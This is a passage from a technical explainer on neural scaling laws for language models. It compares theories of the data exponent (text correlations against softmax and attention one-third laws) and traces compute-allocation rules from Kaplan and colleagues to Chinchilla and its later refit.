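The theory also predicts how the loss curves for different context lengths are related. The team measured the loss separately for predictions made with n = 1, 2 and more tokens of context. These curves are far apart on an ordinary plot, but multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing each D by n^(2β) should make them overlap. They largely did for both collections, and the overlap got visibly worse when the team moved β outside its measured range. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves overlapped best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. With a β of 0.65, the formula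 gives a data exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185, although the model's learning curve still agreed with 0.185.

The derivation assumes that once a model can detect correlations at some distance, it quickly learns to use everything within that distance. If this learning is slow, its smaller exponent determines how the loss scales. For predictions from up to 12 tokens of context, the team found that the loss approached its floor faster than D^(−0.185), as the assumption requires. They expect the assumption to fail for kernels and shallow networks. So even in this theory, the exponent depends partly on the learner, and the team leave open the possibility that an undiscovered architecture could have a larger one.

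The tests cover short stretches of text. Even with the largest training sets, the useful context was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can process 100,000 or more. On WikiText, correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the data exponent would change once the useful context passed that length. The estimate of γ for WikiText uses only three context lengths, and it relies on the losses of trained networks because nobody can count all the possible sequences of even ten tokens. Still, γ probably describes the text rather than the architecture, since several architectures gave similar values, including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

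### Why softmax could give an exponent of one third

The opposing argument starts from the last step of a language model, in which the softmax function converts the network's scores for every possible next token into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. To give one token nearly all the probability, the network must score that token far above all the others.

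Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, show that this makes learning slow. Let s be the typical spread of the scores. When s is large, most of the remaining loss comes from inputs where the two best tokens are nearly tied. The share of inputs that are close enough to a tie to cause trouble is proportional to 1/s, so

loss ≈ c/s

for some constant c. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is c/s². The larger s becomes, the weaker the push to increase it. If s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², then s³ grows in proportion to training time t, and

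s ∝ t^(1/3), so loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Training for eight times as long doubles the spread and halves the reducible loss. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the learning rate and batch size are constant and the model sees each token once, training time is proportional to D, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

This argument doesn't require a power law in the data. The correct probabilities must be peaked, meaning concentrated on a few tokens, and the argument applies only while s is large but still well short of its target. In a one-layer toy network, the loss fell much faster when the correct probabilities were nearly even. When they were peaked, the exponent was close to 1/3, and it remained so when Liu and colleagues added layers or put power laws into the data. Lee and colleagues' single-layer experiments with different optimisers also gave an exponent of about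 1/3.

Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, solved a similar one-layer model that included the noise from training on small batches. Both the loss and the share of wrong answers fell with an exponent of 1/3. But the exponent for wrong answers depends on the noise. In their model, lowering the learning rate during training can bring it close to 1/2, while the loss falls more slowly with the number of steps.

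Kühn and colleagues don't claim that the structure of the data is irrelevant, and they also combined the one-third law with the long-tail theory. Suppose a task consists of many sub-tasks with frequencies proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and the network learns each one at the one-third rate. The total error then falls with whichever exponent is smaller, 1/3 or Hutter's a/(1+a). The one-third law would set the exponent only if a were above 0.5, or if the network were too small to learn the rare sub-tasks at all, in which case its error would approach a floor with an exponent of 1/3.

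### From the output to attention

Liu and colleagues tested the law on Pythia by measuring the loss at checkpoints saved during training. They fitted a power law plus a constant to each model's losses, and the exponents were close to 1/3. After they subtracted the constants, the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided.

This is good evidence about training curves but weaker evidence about learning curves, because all the points for a model come from one run. It is also consistent with both views. Each Pythia model has a fixed size, and Kühn and colleagues point out that such a model may spend late training refining common patterns it already represents. It would then approach its floor with an exponent of 1/3 even if the data determined the exponent for larger and larger models.

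Another result fit the original explanation poorly. The spread of Pythia's output scores grew roughly as t^(1/3) at first, but later it stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026) proposed that the bottleneck is in attention. Each attention head uses a softmax to set the weight on each earlier token, and many heads concentrate on very few tokens.

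In a toy network with one softmax in the middle and another at the output, the loss eventually fell with an exponent of 1/3 if either softmax had to produce a peaked distribution. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores inside some attention heads kept growing at about the predicted rate late in training, while the output scores did not.

They then removed the output softmax from the training objective. They trained a 160-million-parameter student to match a trained model's raw output scores, using squared error as the loss. The spread of the student's output scores soon stopped growing, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing. The last part of the loss curve had an exponent of about 1/3, so the output softmax can't be the only bottleneck. The experiment doesn't show that attention causes the slow learning, because the heads still had their softmax. Testing that would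 require changing the attention mechanism and seeing whether the exponent changes.

### Width and depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the one-third law with two claims about model size. They propose that

loss = E + A/t^(1/3) + B/width + C/depth

where the constants A, B and C depend on the data and the architecture, but the exponents do not. Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token, and depth is the number of layers.

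The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere. For two random directions in a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves this source of error. This halving holds only when the network represents nearly all the features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that when a toy model leaves many features out, its loss is the total frequency of the missing ones. The exponent then depends on the data, as in the long-tail theory.

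Across several families of open language models, the fitted width exponent is 0.91 ± 0.04. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts the match but notes that it doesn't identify the mechanism. A better test would be whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature frequencies.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes the depth term to averaging. It reports that most layers in language models make small, similar changes to each token's representation. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over twice as many layers halves the squared error. The paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. It doesn't explain why the layers behave so similarly, which *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) tries to explain. In simpler models with linear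 attention, the depth exponent does depend on a power law in the data.

A transformer's parameter count N is about 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), and the formula becomes the additive form with both exponents equal to 1/3.

### Fits with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to Pythia, the Chinchilla runs and Farseer, the set of models that Li and colleagues trained for *Predictable Scale*. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

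| Models | Variable | Exponent in theory | Exponent when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Training data | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Training data | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

These values are close to the predictions, and the two data exponents are the most impressive because different groups trained the models. Taken at face value, though, the error margins suggest that the agreement is not exact, since the Chinchilla width exponent is about two error margins below 1 and the Farseer parameter exponent is about three error margins below 1/3.

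In their fits, Liu and Gore also excluded the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total, because they expect the formula to hold only for well-trained models. They chose how many to drop by minimising the uncertainty in the fitted constants. Excluding these runs is reasonable for a law about the limit of long training, but it makes the law hard to refute for less well-trained models. Li and colleagues concluded from the same Farseer runs that the data exponent changes with model size.

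The exponent estimated from the Chinchilla experiments depends on the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues published 0.28, while Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.37 from an additive fit and an average of 0.41 from separate curves. A prediction of 1/3 falls within this range, but so would 0.3 or 0.4.

These fits don't test the central claim that changing the data changes only the coefficients. The three families differ in text, tokens, architecture and tuning all at once, and all were trained on broad collections of text. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

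### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli and colleagues varied the data while keeping the network much the same. Their simplest data set consisted of random walks on a graph of 8,192 nodes, joined at random by about 53,000 links. Each step of a walk followed one of the available links, all equally likely, and a two-layer transformer learned to predict the next node. Neither the nodes nor the links had power-law frequencies, and the correlation between positions in a walk decayed exponentially with the number of steps between them.

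The loss still fell as a power law plus a constant, with a data exponent of about 0.75, or 0.68 on a smaller graph of about 1,000 nodes. The curves were broadly similar when the links were drawn from a model that produces a few highly connected nodes and so does contain power laws.

A much simpler method, which counts how often each node follows each other node and uses the frequencies as its predictions, would learn faster. Its excess loss falls as 1/D, an exponent of 1. The data are the same, so the transformer's lower exponent must reflect how it learns. The transformer's task is harder because it must also learn that only the current node matters.

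The team then made the data more like language. They trained on text generated from the frequencies of word-fragment pairs, then on text from one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally on real web pages.

| Training data | Data exponent | Parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Token pairs | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
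| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web text, same training settings | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Web text, standard settings | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Barkeshli and colleagues describe the data exponent as fairly stable at about 0.5 from token pairs to real language. That description relies on the last row, a run with standard settings that also had a longer context and larger batches. The other rows use maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts starting weights and learning rates as the network gets wider. In the rows with matching settings, the data exponent declines steadily from 0.75 to 0.41, and a four-layer transformer gave 0.36 on web text. The web-text exponents with matching settings vary by about 0.09 between model sizes, which makes the last few steps of the decline uncertain but does not cast doubt on the gap between random walks and language.

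This makes it hard to believe that every transformer with a softmax has a data exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore could reply that the random walk is outside their theory. The walker has about 13 equally likely next steps from each node, and it's unclear whether a distribution that is flat over 13 of 8,192 nodes counts as peaked.

### Comparing 0.15, 0.33 and 0.5

The three figures for language come from different procedures.

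| Source | Data exponent | Constant for irreducible loss | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues | 0.14 to 0.19 | No | 8 to 64 |
| Liu and Gore, Chinchilla runs | 0.34 | Yes | 1 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.36 to 0.51 | Yes | 1 |

The missing constant could explain most of the gap between 0.15 and 0.33. According to Liu and Gore's fit to the Chinchilla runs, a very large model would have a loss of

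1.785 + 1084 × D^(−1/3)

As in the earlier example, a straight line on log-log axes gives too small an exponent.

| Range of D | Exponent of the straight line |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.16 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 0.10 |
| 10 billion to 100 billion | 0.05 |

WikiText-103 has about 100 million words, so the first row is the nearest comparison. The texts and tokens differ, so this only shows that a power law with an exponent of exactly one third could appear to have an exponent of 0.16 if the fit left out the constant. The TinyStories results may show the same effect. The interval for the measured exponent was 0.177 to 0.195 with the five smallest training sets and 0.149 to 0.175 with the twelve smallest, a drop that an omitted constant would produce. A limited context window would also flatten the curve, which is why Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues say they used only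 the smaller sets. On WikiText, the exponent did not fall when larger sets were included.

The close match between their predictions and measurements doesn't rule this out, because they omitted the constant from both fits. They fitted straight lines to the loss at different context lengths to estimate γ, and at different values of D to estimate the data exponent. If part of the loss is irreducible, both slopes shrink by about the same factor, while β stays the same. The formula γ/(2β) could then match the measured exponent even though both were too small. So the match supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than it supports the value of 0.15.

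For that mechanism to give an exponent of 1/3 on TinyStories, γ would have to be about 0.59 rather than 0.325, as it would be if roughly 45% of the loss over the fitted range were irreducible. The compression estimates that Dębowski collected allow for irreducible loss and still imply a γ of only about 0.2, although compression programs are weaker learners than transformers.

Liu and Gore suggest a different reconciliation, in which exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and 1/3 describes later training. This can't be right if the text itself limits the exponent to around 0.15. When two sources of error add up, the one that falls more slowly eventually makes up most of the total, so a curve limited by D^(−0.15) could not keep falling as D^(−0.33). Either the text allows an exponent above 0.15, or the one-third law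 fails with enough data.

Repeated passes over the data are unlikely to explain why 0.15 is the lowest figure, since Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that they would help models learn more from each token and so raise the data exponent. But repetition does change what the curves measure. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues tuned the number of passes to get the lowest loss at each D, so their curves should show how much a model can learn from a sample of that size. In single-pass training, D also fixes the number of steps, and slow optimisation can limit the loss even when the model could learn more from the text.

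The gap between 0.33 and 0.5 is less puzzling. Changing the training settings moved Barkeshli and colleagues' exponent for web text from 0.51 to 0.41, and changing the fit moved the Chinchilla exponent from 0.28 to 0.41. With a constant included in the fit, the evidence for language therefore supports a data exponent between about 0.3 and 0.5, but doesn't yet single out 1/3.

### An experiment to separate the two views

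The easiest test would be to refit the existing TinyStories and WikiText results with a constant added for the loss floor, both in the learning curves and in the estimate of γ. If text sets the exponents, they should still differ between the two collections. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents for both should move to about 1/3. However, the floor is hard to estimate from such a narrow range of losses.

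Artificial text avoids this, because its designer can calculate the irreducible loss exactly. Artificial grammars already exist that let researchers change γ and β independently. Researchers could generate one text with a γ/(2β) of 0.15 and another with 0.5, both with peaked next-token distributions. They could then train the same transformer on each text twice, once with a single pass over the data and once with as many passes as help.

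If the text alone sets the exponent, it should be 0.15 on the first text and 0.5 on the second, however many passes the model makes. If learning alone sets it, single-pass training should give 1/3 on both. The text and the learning process could also each impose a limit, as in Kühn and colleagues' model. The first text would then give 0.15 with single or repeated passes, while the second would give 1/3 with a single pass and rise towards 0.5 with repeated passes, because the extra steps would remove the limit that the softmax imposes.

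## How did error curves become rules for spending compute?

Developers could use the curves without knowing where the exponents come from. A company planning a large training run usually knows its compute budget C, the number of arithmetic operations it can use, and must decide how to divide it between a larger network and more data. With a formula for error in terms of N and D, it can calculate which division gives the lowest predicted error.

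The calculation also needs the cost of training. For each token, a transformer performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of one pass over the data as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

### The cheapest way to reach a given error

Rosenfeld and colleagues had already used this proportionality in 2019. If every network makes the same number of passes over its data, the cost is proportional to N × D. They looked for the N and D that reach a chosen error with the smallest product, using the additive form

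error = E + a × D^(−α) + b × N^(−β)

where α is the data exponent and β the parameter exponent.

To find the best pair, start from any N and D, then make the network 1% larger and the data set 1% smaller. The cost stays almost the same. The parameter term falls by about β% of its value, and the data term rises by about α% of its value. If the fall is larger than the rise, the error has gone down at no extra cost, so the original pair was not the best one. If the rise is larger, the opposite change would help. At the best pair the two effects cancel:

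α × a × D^(−α) = β × b × N^(−β)

In the earlier made-up example, error = 0.1 + 10/√D + 10/√N, the D and N terms have equal exponents and coefficients, so the best N equals D. A network with a million parameters trained on 10,000 examples had an error of 0.21. A network with about 33,000 parameters trained on 33,000 examples has the same error and takes about a ninth as much compute to train.

The condition also determines how N and D should grow. It makes N^β proportional to D^α, and combining this with C ∝ N × D gives

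N ∝ C^(α/(α + β))

D ∝ C^(β/(α + β))

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) later published these growth laws with α and β swapped. Whichever quantity has the smaller exponent must grow faster, because its term in the error falls more slowly. If the exponents are equal, N and D both grow as √C, so a hundred times the compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the data. If the parameter exponent is half the data exponent, N grows as C^(2/3) and D only as C^(1/3).

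Rosenfeld and colleagues' fitted exponents imply that the best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.55 for ImageNet and C^0.57 for WikiText-103, so parameters and training data grow at nearly the same rate. For their smaller data sets, the growth ranges from C^0.26 to C^0.82, but the exponents fitted to those sets are less reliable.

For all of ImageNet, the compute rule gives a much smaller network than the rule for the largest useful model. The largest useful network has about 700 million parameters. With the same fitted constants, the most compute-efficient network for that much data has about 12 million, less than half the size of ResNet-50. The larger network suits someone who has run out of images but has compute to spare, while the smaller one suits someone who can easily get more images but has to pay for compute.

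### From a target error to hardware

Hestness and colleagues used their error curves to make arguments about data collection and hardware, but gave no rule for spending a fixed compute budget. They pointed out that chip designers who know the exponent can estimate how much a faster chip would reduce error. The exponent also helps in judging shortcuts such as low-precision arithmetic, which can reduce accuracy by up to 20%. If the shortcut saves enough time to train a larger model on more data, the developer may recover the lost accuracy.

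In 2019, Hestness and colleagues projected the data, model size and compute needed to reach a target error. They also worked out how to cut the time for one pass over the word model's data from 84 years to about a week. This would take 2,048 processors, each running at 14.5% of its peak speed, and a version of the LSTM that needs less compute.

This procedure uses more compute than necessary to reach the target because it picks the network with the lowest error for a given D. Near that minimum, the error hardly changes with N, so a slightly smaller network would have almost the same error and take noticeably less compute to train. When more data is available, it is better to use a smaller network than the one chosen from the 2017 curves and put the saved compute into training on more examples.

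### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues made the compute budget a central question. They described the two papers by Hestness and colleagues as perhaps the closest to their own work. They also noted that a paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which appeared after they had finished their own, used a similar formula.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and fitted separate power laws for how the loss changes when it is limited by parameter count, training set size or compute.

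| Limit on the loss | How they measured it | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Many model sizes, trained almost to convergence on all the text | 0.076 | 16% |
| Data | One large model, trained on subsets until the test loss stopped falling | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | The best model size for each budget | 0.050 | 11% |

With a compute exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no constant for irreducible loss. They knew that the curves must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this in their measurements.

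### A formula in powers of 1/D

They also fitted one formula to runs that varied both N and D:

loss = ((N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D)^0.103

Here N_c and D_c are constants. With unlimited data, the loss falls as N^(−0.076), and with an unlimited model it falls as D^(−0.103), slightly faster than in the separate law for data.

This differs from the additive form because Kaplan and colleagues wanted a loss that expands in whole powers of 1/D when D is large. For a fixed model, their formula then becomes approximately

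loss ≈ (loss with unlimited data) + constant/D

so ten times as much data removes 90% of the remaining gap. In an additive formula with a data exponent of 0.103, it would remove only 21%.

Kaplan and colleagues relied on the sampling argument that Bahri and colleagues later developed for the variance-limited regimes, but they called it speculative. It assumes that random sampling matters more than other sources of variation, such as small batches. Without a good fit to data, they would not have been very confident in it.

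Barkeshli and colleagues object that fractional powers of D are expected in some situations, citing Hestness and colleagues and Hutter, and report that the field has not adopted the formula. But Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, and the formula also gives a fractional power for a model of unlimited size. The 2017 translation networks are a better test because their size was fixed, and they approached their plateaus with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300 rather than 1.

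Even these exponents don't rule out the formula, because the gap falls as 1/D only when D is very large. The exponent is about 0.43 when the data term in the brackets is ten times the parameter term, and about 0.75 when the two terms are equal. A fit over a limited range could easily give an exponent well below 1.

### Dividing the budget

Kaplan and colleagues based their advice about budgets on a different formula, which describes the loss partway through training when data is unlimited:

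loss = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size, and N_c and S_c are constants fitted to these runs. The formula has the same additive structure as Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, with steps in place of data, so the best split again depends on the exponents. The exponent for steps is about ten times the one for parameters, so at the best split the step term is about a tenth of the parameter term. A developer therefore gets the lowest loss for a given amount of compute by stopping training when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

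That was unusual advice, because researchers typically trained until the loss had almost stopped falling. Compared with training a model to within 2% of its final loss, Kaplan and colleagues' method reached the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

The amount of data also depends on the batch size. Larger batches give a more reliable direction for each step, but beyond a critical size the extra examples add little. This critical size grows as the loss falls, so better models can use larger batches. With ten times the compute, the best model size increases 5.4 times, the batch size 1.7 times and the number of steps only 1.07 times. In terms of compute,

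N ∝ C^0.73

D ∝ C^0.27

They got the exponent of 0.73 from the best model sizes they measured, and their formula predicts a similar 0.71. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, so the exact size matters less than the exponents suggest. But this also makes the best size hard to locate, and a small error in it at each compute budget can change the exponent.

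Kaplan and colleagues' formula for N and D gives a different split. If it described a single pass over the data, Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition would make N grow as C^0.57 and D as C^0.43. But the runs used to fit it could repeat the same text, so the two formulas describe different experiments. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed a conflict that this difference doesn't resolve. If D grows only as C^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) under their data law. Their compute law has the loss falling as C^(−0.050), so at some budget it predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law.

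They estimated that the advice and the data law would conflict at about 9 × 10^23 operations, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. They thought the most obvious explanation was that the laws break down by then, but they also suggested that the conflict might mark the point where a model has learned everything it reliably can from text. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind's Gopher, a language model from 2021, used 5.76 × 10^23 operations, so developers soon had budgets at which the conflict could arise.

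### GPT-3 and its successors

OpenAI applied the advice to GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, cites the scaling analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". For example, the version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters used roughly as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million parameters.

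The full GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^23 operations. For that amount of compute, Kaplan and colleagues' fit recommends a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size, trained on only 100 to 170 billion tokens. GPT-3 was thus smaller than the formula recommends and was trained on more data. To follow the formula, OpenAI would have had to extrapolate far beyond the largest model in the original study, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

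GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted compute trend for another two orders of magnitude. This supported the loss forecast but didn't show that the split of compute between model size and training text was right, because the trend doesn't indicate how well a smaller model trained on more text would have done with the same compute.

Other developers built larger models but kept the amount of data about the same. Hoffmann and colleagues list the following models.

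| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to the 2020 advice and to GPT-3's example. The advice explains only part of it. Under the 2020 exponents, a model three times the size of GPT-3 should get about 1.5 times as much data, or 450 billion tokens. MT-NLG is about that size but was trained on 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that N and D should grow in about equal proportion.

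### Three questions about growth

Kaplan and colleagues remarked that Hestness and colleagues had found that data must grow faster than model size, whereas their own study found that it can grow more slowly. Training set size D grows with parameter count N as N^1.45 for the 2017 word models and as N^0.74 in the 2020 study. As explained earlier, the two studies asked different questions, and how best to split a compute budget between model size and data is a third.

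| Question | Source | Growth in data when the model doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Which model has the lowest error on a fixed data set? | Hestness and colleagues, word models | 2.7 times |
| How much data keeps a model from overfitting? | Kaplan and colleagues | 1.7 times |
| Which split of a compute budget gives the lowest error? | Kaplan and colleagues | 1.3 times |
| Which split of a compute budget gives the lowest error? | Rosenfeld and colleagues, WikiText-103 | 1.7 times |

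A fixed data set has a best model size only if a model can be too large for it. Hestness and colleagues had removed most regularisation, so an oversized network could overfit and do worse. Kaplan and colleagues used dropout and stopped training when the test loss stopped improving. In their formula, a larger model always has a lower loss, so there is no best size.

They set the acceptable penalty for overfitting at about 0.02, the difference in loss between runs with different random seeds, which gave

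D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

A model the size of GPT-3 would need about a trillion tokens to meet this condition, over three times what it received. GPT-3's training was still consistent with the 2020 paper, in which Kaplan and colleagues warned that avoiding overfitting is usually not the most efficient use of compute. On a fixed compute budget, a developer can accept some penalty from limited data if the compute saved can be used to improve the model by more than that penalty.

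The last two rows of the table are different answers to the same question. If the WikiText-103 exponents also held for large language models, the best amount of training data would grow about 2.7 times with a tenfold increase in compute, instead of 1.9 times. But Rosenfeld and colleagues' largest text model had 41 million parameters and their largest text dataset had 100 million words, so their results were too little evidence to overturn the 2020 advice.

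## Why did later studies change the split between parameters and data?

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their results overturned the 2020 advice. They concluded that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, both would grow about tenfold, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 exponents give about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text.

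### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. In one, they trained each model size four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and lowered the learning rate tenfold over each planned length. They plotted every run's loss against the compute used so far and noted which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. Power laws fitted to these lowest-loss points showed that parameter count N and training data D both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

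Another method compared models of many sizes trained with the same amount of compute. It used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, and within each budget the larger models were trained on fewer tokens. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest are trained on too little text. The lowest point of the curve is the best size for that budget. The growth of the best values with compute gave exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. On two other datasets, the exponent for N was 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

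The last method fitted the additive form to the final losses:

loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

Here α is the parameter exponent and β the data exponent. Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed this form in 2019, but the DeepMind paper cites neither their work nor that of Hestness and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from learning theory. The N term is the gap between an ideal predictor and the best possible transformer with N parameters. The D term is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Since each model was trained on nearly all its text only once, this term combines the effects of limited data and limited training.

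The additive fit had N growing as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54. These exponents are close to the other results, but small differences in exponents lead to large differences in predictions over a long extrapolation.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Tokens for 67 billion parameters | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion | 21 trillion |
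| Runs of equal cost | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Additive fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion | 94 trillion |

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

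Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every measure. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. However, Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much data, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

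Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher does not isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam, stored its weights at higher precision, and had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. In smaller models, the changes to the optimiser and precision lowered the loss by themselves. A smaller experiment isolates the split better. At 10^21 operations, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model of 4.7 billion parameters and the envelope method gives 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of about these sizes with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens instead of 35 billion, finished with the lower loss.

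### The allocation, step by step

At the best split, the condition from the previous section is α × A × N^(−α) = β × B × D^(−β). Combining it with C = 6 × N × D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α + β))

D = (C/6) / N

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α + β)). Chinchilla's budget was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.88 × 10^23 operations, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10^22.

The coefficients in the body of the DeepMind paper are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these,

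G = (138.2 / 115.0)^(1/0.62) ≈ 1.34

N ≈ 1.34 × (9.8 × 10^22)^(0.28/0.62) ≈ 32 billion

D ≈ 3.0 trillion

So the published formula gives a model less than half the size of the one DeepMind built. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same form and obtained A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The same steps then give

G = (167.6 / 762.8)^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.120

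N ≈ 0.120 × (9.8 × 10^22)^(0.3658/0.7136) ≈ 73 billion

D ≈ 1.3 trillion

which is almost exactly Chinchilla.

| Source of the split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published coefficients, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original coefficients, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted coefficients | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as built | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

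### What was wrong with the first fit

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have DeepMind's measurements, so they recovered them from a figure in DeepMind's paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left out five runs that used very little data for the model's size and had unusually high losses.

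DeepMind's published fit had two faults. First, the team rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded value appears only in comments in the paper's source files. Second, their fitting program averaged the error over runs instead of summing it. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best coefficients, as one of the lead authors later confirmed.

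The early stop also explains why the reported interval for the exponent of N was so narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their estimate of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, agrees with the other two DeepMind methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data independently and got an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's.

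Following the faulty formula would have raised the loss less than the table suggests. According to the refitted formula, the best split of Chinchilla's budget gives a loss of 1.974, while the faulty formula's split, 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, gives 1.980. Closing that gap would take about 26% more compute. Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000, which a well-split training run could have reached with half the compute.

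As in the 2020 study, the loss changes too little near the best split to locate it precisely. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. When they put the five unusual runs back, the best ratio was about 26, but the standard error of the coefficient B grew to about five times B itself.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

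Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the change to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used the losses partway through as the results for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule planned for a shorter run. This makes training on less data look worse than it is. The explanation is plausible, but in later experiments the schedule had little effect on the split.

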